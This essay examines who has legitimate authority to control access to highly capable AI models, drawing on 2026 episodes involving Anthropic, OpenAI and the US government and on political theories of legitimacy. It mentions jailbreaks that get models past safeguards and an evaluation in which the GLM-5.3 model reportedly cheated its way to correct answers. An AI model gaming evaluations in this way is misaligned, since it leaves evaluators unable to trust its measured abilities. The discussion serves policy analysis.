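# Legitimate authority over access to highly capable AI systems

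## What controlling access to an AI system involves

Controlling access to an AI system means deciding who may use it, in what form, from what date and under what conditions. For most software, the seller decides this alone and few outsiders take an interest. Some AI models have become an exception because of what they can do. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than "all but the most skilled humans". Over the next few months the US government became increasingly involved in decisions about access to models from Anthropic and from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

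How much anyone can decide about access to a model depends on the form in which people get it, specifically on who holds a copy.

### Who holds the weights

A highly capable AI model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text and code. Training takes a great deal of computing power, but the resulting weights are stored in files that are easy to copy. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further, for instance until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

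Most people reach the strongest models through hosted access, where the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs and users send requests over the internet. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, give different customers different versions, and close accounts. Anthropic did much of this with a single model in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of organisations doing defensive security work, share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for potentially harmful hacking tasks. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days so that its staff could study attempts to get round the safeguards.

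With hosted access, the developer can limit or withdraw use at any time, and a government with jurisdiction over the developer can order it to do so. How narrowly the developer can apply such an order depends on what it knows about its users. On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Users can also get around hosted controls with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. Closing an account also doesn't take back what the user already has, such as a list of unrepaired flaws, which remains useful to whoever holds it.

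In an open-weight release, the developer lets anyone download the model's files. It can publish a better version later, but neither it nor a government can recall the old one. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue that this affects pre-release review. A reviewer can give weight to a hosted model's safeguards, but attackers can remove those of an open-weight model after release, so the threshold for clearing it may be prohibitively high. Governments can still forbid domestic companies to host a given model or refuse to buy products that contain it, but neither measure affects copies on private machines. Stolen weights are just as impossible to recall, even though the developer never chose to release them.

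The US government has left open-weight models out of its pre-release reviews. The framework for those reviews explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026). The framework also depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that "China doesn't care about that."

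In a staged release, the developer gives a small group access first, watches what happens, and then widens access. The developer can stop or reverse the release while the model is hosted, but not after an open-weight release. Developers usually stage the release of a model with strong hacking skills so that trusted partners, the organisations given early access, can repair their own systems before others can attack them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins judge that a few weeks' lead may have been all that defenders needed in the case of Mythos. They doubt that the same approach would work for a model that helped people make biological weapons, since vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer to prepare than a software patch.

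Developers use a model inside their own company before any of this happens, and that use gets the least attention. Anthropic had been running Mythos Preview for weeks, and had found thousands of previously unknown flaws with it, before it told the public that the model existed. At that stage only the developer can limit use, unless a law or an agreement gives someone else a say, and outsiders may not know the model exists. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that some of the most serious future risks may arise at this stage, where rules about release have no effect. The US government has addressed internal use at least twice. Its June directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the August framework, as Axios reported it, would limit and log employees' access to a model during the government's review.

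### One skill, two uses

States have long controlled dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares advanced AI models with the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between exporting countries. The comparison holds only partly. A regulator can set a limit on a laser's power or wavelength, but a general-purpose model can do a vast range of things, and its dangerous abilities grow out of its useful ones. Anthropic attributes the hacking skill of Mythos Preview to its general strength in coding and reasoning. A developer that tried to leave out the hacking skill would probably make the model worse at programming.

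Attackers and defenders start with the same steps when they use an AI model to find a software flaw. The model reads the code, looks for a place where unexpected input could make the program misbehave, and constructs such an input to test the suspicion. Defenders need this test as much as attackers do, because it shows that the flaw is real and how urgent it is. Their work differs only after the test, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker develops the test into an exploit, a working method of crashing or taking over other people's machines.

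One flaw that Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Anthropic reported the flaw and the maintainers patched it, but an attacker with the same output could have used it against firewalls that run on OpenBSD. Whoever finds such a flaw has the advantage until the maintainers learn of it and users install the patch, so it matters a lot who gets a capable model first.

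The two uses need not advance at the same pace. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described its new model as better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model identified bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI added that such tests cannot capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

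Sorting good requests from bad ones is hard because a security engineer and an attacker may type the same words. OpenAI acknowledges that defensive and offensive work can look alike at first. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block ambiguous requests and many that were probably harmless, and accepted that this would frustrate legitimate users.

This ambiguity was central to the dispute that took Fable 5 offline. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic said that a report of these findings prompted the government's directive, but called the behaviour routine defensive work. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration.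 Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, as AsiaOne reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

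Controls tend to restrict who can use an AI system and under what conditions, because nobody can remove a skill's harmful uses without also losing some of its beneficial ones.

### Four powers over a model

Public argument about "controlling AI" often runs together four powers that different institutions could hold, and that call for different evidence.

Permitting training is the power to decide whether a developer may build a model at all. Whoever holds it must decide before there is a finished model to test, using forecasts or rough measures such as the amount of computing power. The American measures of 2026 covered in this history all dealt with models that developers had already built or were preparing to release. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions one proposal to control training, Andrea Miotti's call for an international treaty banning superintelligence,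 which would make some models illegal to build.

Permitting release means deciding whether a finished model may leave the company. At this stage, evaluators can test the model itself. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for a system like the one for new drugs, in which a developer would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. By contrast, the section on frontier models in President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (June 2026) does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

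Choosing which people or organisations can use a model requires knowing about the applicants as well as the model: what systems they run, how well they guard their accounts, and whether they are who they claim to be. Developers make this choice whenever they pick trusted partners. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

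A shutdown order ends use that has already begun. It works on hosted models but not on open weights, for the reasons above. It also burdens a different group, the people who have come to rely on the model. Anthropic objected in June that the government was recalling a commercial product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

A restriction on who may use an AI system can, in practice, shut the system down or delay its release. The June directive formally excluded only foreign nationals, but its effect was a shutdown. The government's request that OpenAI begin GPT-5.6 with a short list of customers was also formally about users, but it postponed the release for everyone else. A White House official could therefore deny that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for wider launch ("No such permission is required or granted") while Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that it had given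 the green light. It can also be unclear whether a limit is voluntary. OpenAI described its limited launch as a response to a request, made while officials were still working out the rules. Two weeks earlier, the same government had forced the newest models of OpenAI's main competitor off the market.

### The events of 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, under a programme it named Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software.
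- **2 June:** President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for examining models with advanced hacking abilities before release.
- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners.
- **12 June:** The government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for all users.
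- **26 June:** The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, more than 100 of them according to a source in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).
- **26 June:** At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 approved customers.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the export controls on Fable 5, which returned to users worldwide the next day.
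- **7 July:** OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release on 9 July, following further government testing and the clearance that Axios reported and the White House disputed.
- **3 August:** The White House had finished the framework that the order called for but did not plan to publish it, as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).
- **13 October:** The framework was still unpublished when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system.

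The people closest to these events disagreed about who was deciding. The White House official who denied clearing GPT-5.6 said that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded in June that the government would now determine which models are too dangerous, although the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said appointees were choosing company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, and complained that the June directive did not meet that standard.

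Anthropic was able to keep Mythos Preview from the public because it held the weights, and the US government was able to take Fable 5 away because Anthropic obeys its orders. Neither fact settles who had the right to make these decisions.

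## What makes an authority legitimate

Developers and governments that control access to an AI model can shape other people's options, while those people cannot do the same to them. This fits the philosopher Seth Lazar's definition of power. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar separates three questions about such power: what its holders use it for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to it. Each question needs its own answer, because a developer may, for example, refuse a dangerous customer for excellent reasons and still have had no right to decide.

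### Power, authority and legitimacy

Authority, in the strict sense, is the ability to create duties. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* sets out the philosopher David Estlund's definitions of authority and legitimacy. A state has authority if its commands can make actions morally required or forbidden. It is legitimate if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. Buchanan's *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002) also distinguishes authority from legitimacy, and argues that legitimacy matters more for judging the use of political power.

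*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule, and ruling as making rules and penalizing those who break them or rewarding those who keep them. This definition fits access decisions well because whoever controls access to a model rarely gives a hospital orders, but the hospital gets the model only if it accepts the conditions.

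A legitimate authority gives people what Buchanan and Keohane call content-independent reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere. A hospital that was refused access to an AI system would have some reason to respect the decision even if it thought the decision was mistaken, much as a club member who agreed to the rules has a reason to follow a silly one. The hospital could still criticise the authority, but it would try to reform the authority rather than evade it.

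"Legitimate" also has a descriptive sense, meaning only that people accept an authority as rightful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, the sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate if its participants held certain beliefs about it. He traced such beliefs to tradition, a leader's charisma or faith in the law. Surveys can measure this acceptance but can't establish a right to rule. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that respondents saw even online censorship as more legitimate when it took legal form, despite the lack of independent courts or guarantees of rights.

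Acceptance still matters in practice. Abiri points to the social media companies, which gave far more people the means to publish yet faced a crisis over who had put them in charge of public speech. Security researchers would probably report fewer flaws to an access authority they distrusted.

The legitimacy of a private company's decision to turn down a customer is rarely in question, because the customer can usually go elsewhere. Lazar holds that the requirements of legitimacy grow with the stakes, and that they apply to private firms as well as states once a firm governs, meaning that it sets and enforces the norms by which some institution works. A developer comes close to governing when it decides which hospitals and banks can search their own systems for flaws before attackers do, especially if no rival offers an equally good model. The developer also cannot rely on its customers' agreement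 to its terms. Consent carries moral weight only where people have a reasonable alternative, Lazar argues, and customers cannot consent on behalf of third parties who are harmed.

### Judging well and having a mandate

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed the service conception of authority to explain how it can ever be right to subject one's will to someone else's, and he revised and defended it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). On this account, in the normal case, an authority is legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. The directives have to be based on those same reasons. They also replace people's own weighing of the matter, so people do not treat a directive as just one more consideration to weigh.

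Suppose twenty organisations each use a restricted model and find the same flaw. Each has reason to warn its users quickly and reason not to tip off attackers. A coordinator who sees all twenty reports can choose a better announcement date than any of them could alone, but that advantage disappears if each organisation reconsiders the date. On Raz's account, they should treat it as settled. His account also implies that authority varies with the person and the subject. The same coordinator might have no authority over a security firm that knows more, or over which hospitals deserve help first.

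Critics have mostly objected that Raz's test misses something about politics. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that the test is inadequate for political authorities. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that sound outcomes cannot fully explain why democratic decisions bind people. The most common moderate criticism is that political authority presupposes a special bond between rulers and ruled. Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community might form such a bond.

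Lazar argues that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, just because he is a dictator. One person's power over others threatens their liberty, their standing as equals and their collective control of their shared life. The last two threats remain even if the ruler makes good decisions. Democratic authorisation removes them because the people then control whether the ruler stays in power.

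In practice, though, voters' authorisation is often weak. They elect a legislature, which passes an act, under which an agency appoints an official, who refuses a hospital access to an AI system. Buchanan and Keohane observe that at some point in such a chain the popular will has only a nominal effect. Raz's account better explains why a mandate can't make an incompetent authority legitimate. If people would do better by ignoring its directives, they have little reason to let those directives replace their own judgement. An access authority therefore needs both a mandate and the ability to judge well, and the weakness of its mandate is a reason to care about how it works from day to day.

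### Input, output and what happens between them

*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) distinguishes two sources of legitimacy, based on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government "by the people" and "for the people". Input legitimacy comes from decisions that express what the governed want. Output legitimacy comes from decisions that serve their common interest by solving problems they could not solve either individually, through markets, or through voluntary cooperation. Output legitimacy also requires institutions such as courts and constitutional rights to stop officials from harming minorities or serving themselves and their clients.

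In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2013) adds to participation and results the quality of the process that connects them, which she calls throughput. She judges it by whether the process is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. She argues that good policy can partly make up for little participation, and wide participation for poor policy, but a good process will not persuade the public to accept bad results or exclusion. A corrupt or biased process, however, casts doubt on both participation and results. If an agency gave one unqualified applicant access as a favour, outsiders would have grounds to suspect its other approvals too.

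Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules without a world electorate. They reject the view that the consent of states is enough, since many states are illegitimate and cannot confer legitimacy. They also reject global democracy as a requirement, because the conditions for it don't exist. Their standard presumptively requires the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. The institution must also avoid persistent serious injustice, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would significantly exceed, and act broadly in line with its stated procedures and goals.

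Outsiders usually can't check these things directly, so Buchanan and Keohane look at whether the institution lets outsiders try. They compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, because in both cases the refusal itself justifies suspicion. They also warn that accountability to the wrong people makes matters worse. The World Bank was highly accountable to its biggest donors, but that did little for the people living under its rules.

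Lazar treats openness as a duty to explain. He imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter. The town meant to give that person authority, but you have no way to confirm that it did, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to confer any. So people must be able to find out whether those with power over them have a right to it and are using it properly. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn which rules officials applied, what evidence they used, whether they treated like cases alike and who authorised them. This does not require a technical account of how an AI model works, or an explanation of every decision to everyone.

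Lazar responds to the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation because most patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. He argues that medical trials can show that a treatment works, and that doctors' interests mostly match their patients'. He contrasts this with a judge keeping a defendant in jail on a prediction of rearrest, which nobody can check because the defendant never had the chance to prove it wrong. Similarly, if an authority refuses an organisation access to a model, nobody learns whether that organisation would have misused it.

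Writers on AI have begun to apply these ideas to the companies that build it. Abiri distinguishes alignment, or whether an AI system safely pursues the right objectives, from the question of who may set those objectives. Companies can improve their procedures by publishing rules and hearing appeals, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about what users may post. In Abiri's view, such procedures can make the way a company moderates speech legitimate, but they don't justify its having that power. He proposes that public institutions write the rules for important models, publish their reasons and revise the rules through public procedures. He adds that people will notice if the public consultation is only ceremonial.

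In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026), who is affiliated with a company, argues that final authority over an AI system's actions in a workplace should belong to the organisation that answers for them, such as a hospital or a bank. He reasons that a developer knows its model best but doesn't know a customer's legal duties or the consequences of a particular action, and so risks "authority without consequence". But he accepts strong upstream control over whether the most capable models should be available at all. His argument therefore supports a hospital's right to decide what a model does on its own network, but gives much less support to a hospital's claim to have the model, because someone could use a stolen account to harm people elsewhere.

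### Seven tests

These accounts differ on the foundation of legitimacy, but their requirements for an authority overlap. The table combines those requirements into seven tests. None of these writers proposes this list, and a reader who gave more weight to Raz or Scharpf could reasonably divide it differently.

Authorisation, as a criterion of legitimacy, comes from Lazar's question of who holds power, Scharpf's input legitimacy and Abiri's argument for public authorship. Competence comes from Raz, Scharpf's output legitimacy, and Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of comparative benefit. Four more criteria come from Lazar's limits on how people may use power: published rules, impartiality, proportionality, and reasons with a right of appeal. Accountability to elected bodies combines Lazar's demand that representatives be able to challenge and replace the powerful with Buchanan and Keohane's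 three elements of accountability (standards, information and sanctions).

| Test | Question to answer yes or no | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Did an elected body, or a law it passed, give this decision-maker the power to make this kind of decision? | The legal text, and an unbroken chain from it to the person who decided |
| Published rules | Could an applicant have read the criteria before applying? | A dated public document, and past decisions that match it |
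| Competence | Does the decision-maker judge the risks better than whoever would otherwise decide? | Staff who can test the model; a record of earlier judgements set against later events |
| Impartiality | Would another applicant with the same relevant features have received the same answer? | Comparisons of similar applicants, admitted and refused; a register of financial and political ties |
| Proportionality | Is this the mildest measure that would achieve the stated aim? | A written account of the milder options and why they would fail; a review date |
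| Reasons and appeal | Did the applicant receive reasons specific enough to answer, and can someone independent of the decision reverse it? | The decision letter, the time limit for review and the number of reversals |
| Accountability to elected bodies | Can elected representatives find out how officials or companies use the power, even in secret cases, and impose a cost for misuse? | The reports that representatives received; a sanction they have used or could use |

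The evidence should cover an authority's conduct as well as its documents. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s enforced its lending standards less strictly for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An auditor who read only the standards would have missed this. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly asks that the power to stop an AI system has been used or tested under independent observation. It also asks that each important decision have a named owner and a record, written before the decision, of who challenged it and what they said.

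Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of their substantive criteria it meets, and the more fully it meets them. The same holds for the seven tests, though adding up the results calls for some caution. If Lazar is right, no amount of competence makes up for missing authorisation. If Schmidt is right, proven favouritism does more damage than a good appeals procedure can repair. An authority that passes all seven tests can still make a wrong decision, which people would then have reason to appeal rather than evade.

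### Where the tests conflict

A developer may be competent to decide who gets access to a model without being authorised to decide. This was arguably Anthropic's position when it chose the first users of Mythos Preview. Its best defence is that nobody else could have chosen, because only Anthropic knew what the model could do and waiting for a legislature would have left serious flaws open. Lazar accepts part of this defence. He holds that a valuable enough end can justify unauthorised power when no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable, and he grants that if companies don't govern new technology responsibly, nobody else will for a while. But he thinks something is still wrong with unauthorised power even when it is justified.

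Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution that falls short of their criteria may still count as legitimate if no feasible alternative exists, having no institution would be bad enough, and it has the resources and the will to correct the fault. These conditions suit a stopgap. A developer might meet them for some months but could hardly keep meeting them for years, especially if it opposed creating an authorised body.

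Elected bodies tend to have the opposite problem. Many legislators can't tell a working exploit from a harmless demonstration, so they will depend on whoever briefs them, quite possibly the developer. Raz's account then gives people little reason to defer to them. Schmidt also notes that more political involvement can make a process work less well. Defenders of elected bodies reply that access decisions aren't purely technical. Someone has to decide how long hospitals should wait for access in order to reduce the risk to everyone else, and skill with software doesn't settle whose interests count for more. Elected bodies can also hire experts, while a group of experts would still need someone else to give it a mandate.

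Legislators who lack the expertise to make detailed decisions can set the aims and limits and have specialists apply them. This lengthens the chain of delegation between citizens and decision-makers, which already worried Buchanan and Keohane. It also works only while legislators understand enough to notice when the specialists drift from the aims, so they still need some expertise of their own.

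Officials' duty to explain their decisions can conflict with the secrecy needed to protect computer systems. For example, a government that announced which power company had an unrepaired security flaw would be helping attackers. Lazar replies that officials owe their explanations to the political community, but can give them to its elected representatives in a secure setting. He thinks armed forces should do the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that classification may cover a decision record's contents but never its existence.

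These measures preserve accountability to elected bodies. They do less for the applicant, which can't challenge evidence it hasn't seen, or for voters, who must trust representatives barred from repeating what they heard. Buchanan and Keohane therefore set a very strong presumption in favour of openness, which officials can rebut with good reasons. They argue that public discussion can correct the harms of too much transparency, but that democracy has no remedy for secret action by officials who are not accountable to the public.

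Whether secrecy is justified in access decisions depends largely on whether officials want to hide evidence or criteria. Evidence of an unrepaired flaw needs to stay secret only until users have installed the patch. Admission criteria seldom need to be secret, even though, as Lazar concedes, people can game rules they know. If the rule is that every user must have a separate account, an applicant who creates separate accounts to satisfy it has done what the authority wanted.

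The hardest conflict concerns people abroad. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could cause unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for the policy. An access authority has the same problem from the start, because hospitals in many countries run the same software. If it gives access only to domestic defenders, foreign patients bear part of the risk. Buchanan and Keohane write that democracies tend to respond only to their own people, which they call a deep flaw from any broadly cosmopolitan standpoint.

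Yet this doesn't show that foreigners should have a vote. Lefkowitz, in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, agrees with the philosopher Tom Christiano that being affected by a decision doesn't establish a claim to global democracy. He argues that countries are not yet so interdependent that justice between their citizens requires a common legal order that substantially erodes state sovereignty. Buchanan and Keohane add that requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. A government could also fairly argue that giving hostile states early access would defeat the purpose of restricting the model.

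These replies are strong arguments against giving people abroad a vote, but much weaker arguments against hearing their views. An authority can take evidence from foreign organisations, publish reasons that they can dispute, and send reports of flaws to the people who maintain shared software, wherever they live. A flaw in a common operating system exposes all countries at once, though it is an open question whether software has already made them more interdependent than Lefkowitz assumes.

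### An invented case: the hospital network

Suppose a network of eleven hospitals applies for early access to a model that finds software flaws. It wants to check its patient-record system, which its own staff partly wrote. The developer, acting under no statute, has admitted 80 trusted partners. Three weeks later, the hospitals receive a two-sentence email saying they do not meet the developer's security requirements. The developer's reviewers had found the hospitals' contractors sharing logins, which meant a thief with one password could have used the model against anyone. The reviewers had earlier admitted a larger hospital chain, a major customer of the developer, whose contractors also shared logins.

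The developer lacked authorisation. Its ownership of the model may give it a legal right to choose its customers, but no elected body asked it to decide which hospitals could defend themselves first. It also did not publish its rules, but kept the security requirements in an internal document. If the network had been able to read them, it could have given each contractor a separate login before applying.

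The developer narrowly meets the standard of competence. Its staff understand the model and know how attackers steal accounts. The hospitals would be poor judges of that risk, because most of the harm from a stolen account would fall on other people. Wang's complaint still has some force, because the developer will not be treating patients when the record system fails, and its reviewers may know little about the harm such a failure does. A competent authority would ask the hospitals about that harm before deciding.

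Whether the developer acted impartially depends on how it treated the larger chain. Lazar suggests testing for impartiality by holding the relevant features of two cases constant and varying one that should not matter. Here the two applicants had the same weakness but paid the developer different amounts, so the decision was not impartial unless the developer can show some other relevant difference. If the chain had replaced its shared logins before receiving access, for instance, the comparison would no longer show favouritism.

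The flat refusal also fails on proportionality. The developer could have given access to five named employees with separate accounts, or had its own staff run the model on the hospitals' code and report only the flaws it found. A refusal would be proportionate if the developer had considered such options and could explain why they wouldn't work. The refusal fails on reasons and appeal as well, because the email did not mention the logins and any reply would go to the team that wrote it. An elected representative might write to the company on the hospitals' behalf, but would have no right to see the file and no power to impose a sanction.

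The developer passes only one of the seven tests, so the hospitals have strong reason to dispute its refusal rather than treat it as final. But its worry about shared logins was sound. The hospitals would still be wrong to borrow another partner's account, because that would expose other people to the risk the developer identified.

The developer could fix much of this within weeks by publishing its requirements, applying them to the larger chain as well, offering a supervised scan, and letting an outside reviewer overturn refusals. It could then meet the criteria for published rules, impartiality, proportionality, and reasons and appeal. It would still lack authorisation and accountability to elected bodies, which it can't supply by itself.

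## Deciding which capabilities to restrict and whom to admit

In the hospital case, the developer had decided to restrict its model and chosen what to ask of applicants before the application arrived. Any authority over access has to make both choices. Restriction gives approved users access while everyone else waits, and its value depends mostly on what people do during that wait.

### The case for a gate and the case against it

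The main argument for restricting access, and the one behind Project Glasswing, is that trusted partners can repair important software before attackers get a similar model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities during their head start.

That number counts flaws found, and a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a patch and users install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested how much the last step matters. Lee used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and security fixes that Firefox browser developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

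The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access does more harm than good in the long run, for three reasons. Restriction leaves decisions about a general-purpose technology with a few companies and officials, who can also use safety measures to punish a firm they dislike. It creates a false sense of security, because other developers will soon match any restricted model. And it draws attention and money away from resilience, meaning faster patching and systems that can withstand an attack. While the US government was tightening access, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks.

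The point about money is weaker than it looks, because withholding a model costs the government little and lifting the restriction would not have restored the agency's budget. A restriction is also meant to improve resilience, since the head start it gives is worthless unless someone uses it to make repairs. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and its objection is much stronger against a lasting one.

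Restrictions on access do tend to persist. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real but expects short reviews to grow longer. Officials who see every model first can delay one without banning it, by running tests a little more slowly and returning calls a few days late, and a developer that fears something worse will not complain. An authority can guard against this by setting an end date in advance and giving written reasons for any extension.

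The release of GLM-5.3 was a rough test of how much restricting access matters. Z.ai published the weights about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, after which anyone could run a model of nearly the same hacking ability without safeguards. Some weeks later Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that little had changed, and that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been open-weight in April. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for such an expensive upheaval.

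I would not put much weight on either month.

Defenders had five months to make repairs with Mythos before September, which may explain why that month was quiet. October was not quiet, but defenders using the same kinds of model may have found many of the flaws themselves.

### Where to set the threshold

An authority that wants to restrict access to AI models needs a rule for which models to restrict. It can base the rule on the computing power used to train a model, on how the model behaves in tests, or on the harm the authority expects the model to cause.

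Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and that an earlier US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers can calculate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. But it is a crude guide to danger, because a very large model may be poor at hacking, and better methods let developers get more capability from the same compute. Toh and Jain would therefore put a model in a stricter category if its compute is high, but never treat low compute as enough to show that a model is safe.

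A threshold based on training compute can miss gains in capability. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that follows the base model. A regulator who counted only the base model's compute would have treated the two models alike, and even one who counted all the training compute would have distinguished them only if the post-training took the total over the threshold.

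Testing the model directly is better, but the result depends on how the test is run. The Decoder reported on a Lyptus Research study that measured models by how long a human would need for the hacking tasks they could manage. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours when it could process two million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and 10.5 hours with ten million. An evaluator who tests a model with few tokens could therefore clear it, even though an attacker using more tokens would find it far more capable.

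Tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an evaluation by the security firm Irregular in which some of GLM-5.3's successes came from breaking the rules. Simulated networks also often lack the staff and alarms that would stop a real attack. Even without cheating, different tests can give conflicting results about a model's relative ability. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's newer Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it scored below the older Mythos Preview on a broader index from the research group Epoch AI.

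Expected harm is the measure closest to what an authority cares about. A simple estimate multiplies the number of people likely to misuse a model by the increase in each one's chance of success, and then by the damage a success would do. If 50 people would misuse it, each gains two percentage points, and a successful attack causes $10 million in damage, the model adds one expected successful attack and $10 million of expected harm. The increase has to be relative to what those people could do with tools they already have. In the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic claimed that less capable models could find the same flaws, which amounted to claiming that this increase was close to zero.

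Evaluators can estimate that increase by testing, but estimates of the number of attackers and the damage are largely guesses. An official who wants a ban can justify one by assuming a big enough disaster, and a developer that wants a release can justify it by assuming a small one. Writing the assumptions down at least lets others dispute them.

The three measures work better in sequence: compute to select models for testing, test results to identify which models need restricted access, and expected harm to set how strict the restrictions should be. Toh and Jain also consider how independently a system acts and where people will use it, and they assign each system to the strictest category that any criterion indicates. This is cautious, but it means one faulty measurement is enough to restrict a harmless model, so developers need a way to contest measurements. Nobody outside government can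 do this for the American threshold, because it is classified.

### Why biology needs an earlier start

Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect models trained for biological research to become useful to people designing weapons, much as training in software engineering gave models hacking skills. Defenders would need vaccines and stockpiles, which take far longer to prepare than a software patch, as well as surveillance for outbreaks and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Even then, Leicht and Phillips-Robins think complete resilience is nearly impossible.

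Restricting access only once a model first shows a dangerous biological capability would leave too little time to build defences. Suppose the defences take two years to build and open-weight developers are six months behind. The restriction provides only six months, so work on the defences has to begin eighteen months before any model has the capability. An authority therefore needs a lower threshold for biology that triggers preparation as well as restriction.

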